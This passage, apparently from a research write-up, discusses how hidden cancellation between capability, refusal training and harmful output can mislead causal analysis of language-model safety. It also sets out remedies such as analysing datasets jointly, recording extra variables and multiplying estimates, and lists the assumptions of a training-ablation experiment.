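Let X₁ be release date, X₂ capability and X₃ the logarithm of H. Here c is the effect of capability on X₃, not compliance. If each noise term has variance 1, the covariance of X₂ and X₃ is ab + a²c + c, which is zero when a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0.5. A method that favors the diagram with the fewest arrows will then select a false one with two arrows over the true one with three.

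In their simulations, analysing datasets jointly made such mistakes less likely, because a false order that fits one dataset usually needs extra arrows in the others. The datasets must share a causal order but differ in which arrows they contain. Suppose refusal training improves less with time on a second set of prompts, so that b is −0.4 there. The covariance for that set is 0.6, but all three arrows are still present. Over both sets, the true order needs six arrows and the false one needs five, so the simple method would still choose the false order. For language models, though, the order of events is mostly known, and a researcher can compare the covariances of 0 and 0.6 directly.

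Recording more variables can also help reveal a hidden effect. Marx and colleagues note that cancellation among three variables is undetectable from patterns of independence alone, but some longer paths make it detectable. For example, a developer might record both the amount of refusal training and the compliance rate. If the training affects harmful output only through compliance, the path from capability to harmful output has the extra step needed to detect cancellation.

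Another approach, used by Yang and colleagues, is to multiply the estimates from several imperfect analyses. For example, one analysis might estimate the effect of capability by adjusting for release date, and another by comparing models released on the same day with different amounts of pretraining. If capability has no effect and at least one analysis rests on correct assumptions, the true product is zero, so a product clearly different from zero is evidence of an effect. A product near zero doesn't establish that there is no effect, because the near-zero estimate may have come from an analysis with incorrect assumptions.

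Soares and colleagues propose using experiments from similar problems to learn how strong an effect can be when the correlation is weak. Experiments on a few model families, with and without refusal training, could in principle calibrate this estimate for other families, so the method reduces the number of experiments needed but still requires some.

### What the experiment would still assume

The comparison between training versions assumes that they differ only in refusal. Leaving out refusal examples could also change a model's style or its skill at certain tasks. Tests on harmless requests would reveal many of these differences but could miss a skill that only harmful requests need. A model trained without refusal examples may also still refuse sometimes because it learned to from pretraining text.

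Matched prompts must make the same request. A translation can lose a technical detail, and a version with tools may require an action where the chat version required only an explanation. Gupta and colleagues faced this problem when they measured conditioned divergence between chat and tool use. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* describes a stricter design that avoids the problem by keeping the user's request word for word and changing only the system prompt, though this design can't be used to test other languages.

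The results also apply only to the prompts and models tested. Models trained for such a study would probably be much smaller than the ones people use most. The effect on overall harmful output also depends on how common the new prompts are in actual use.
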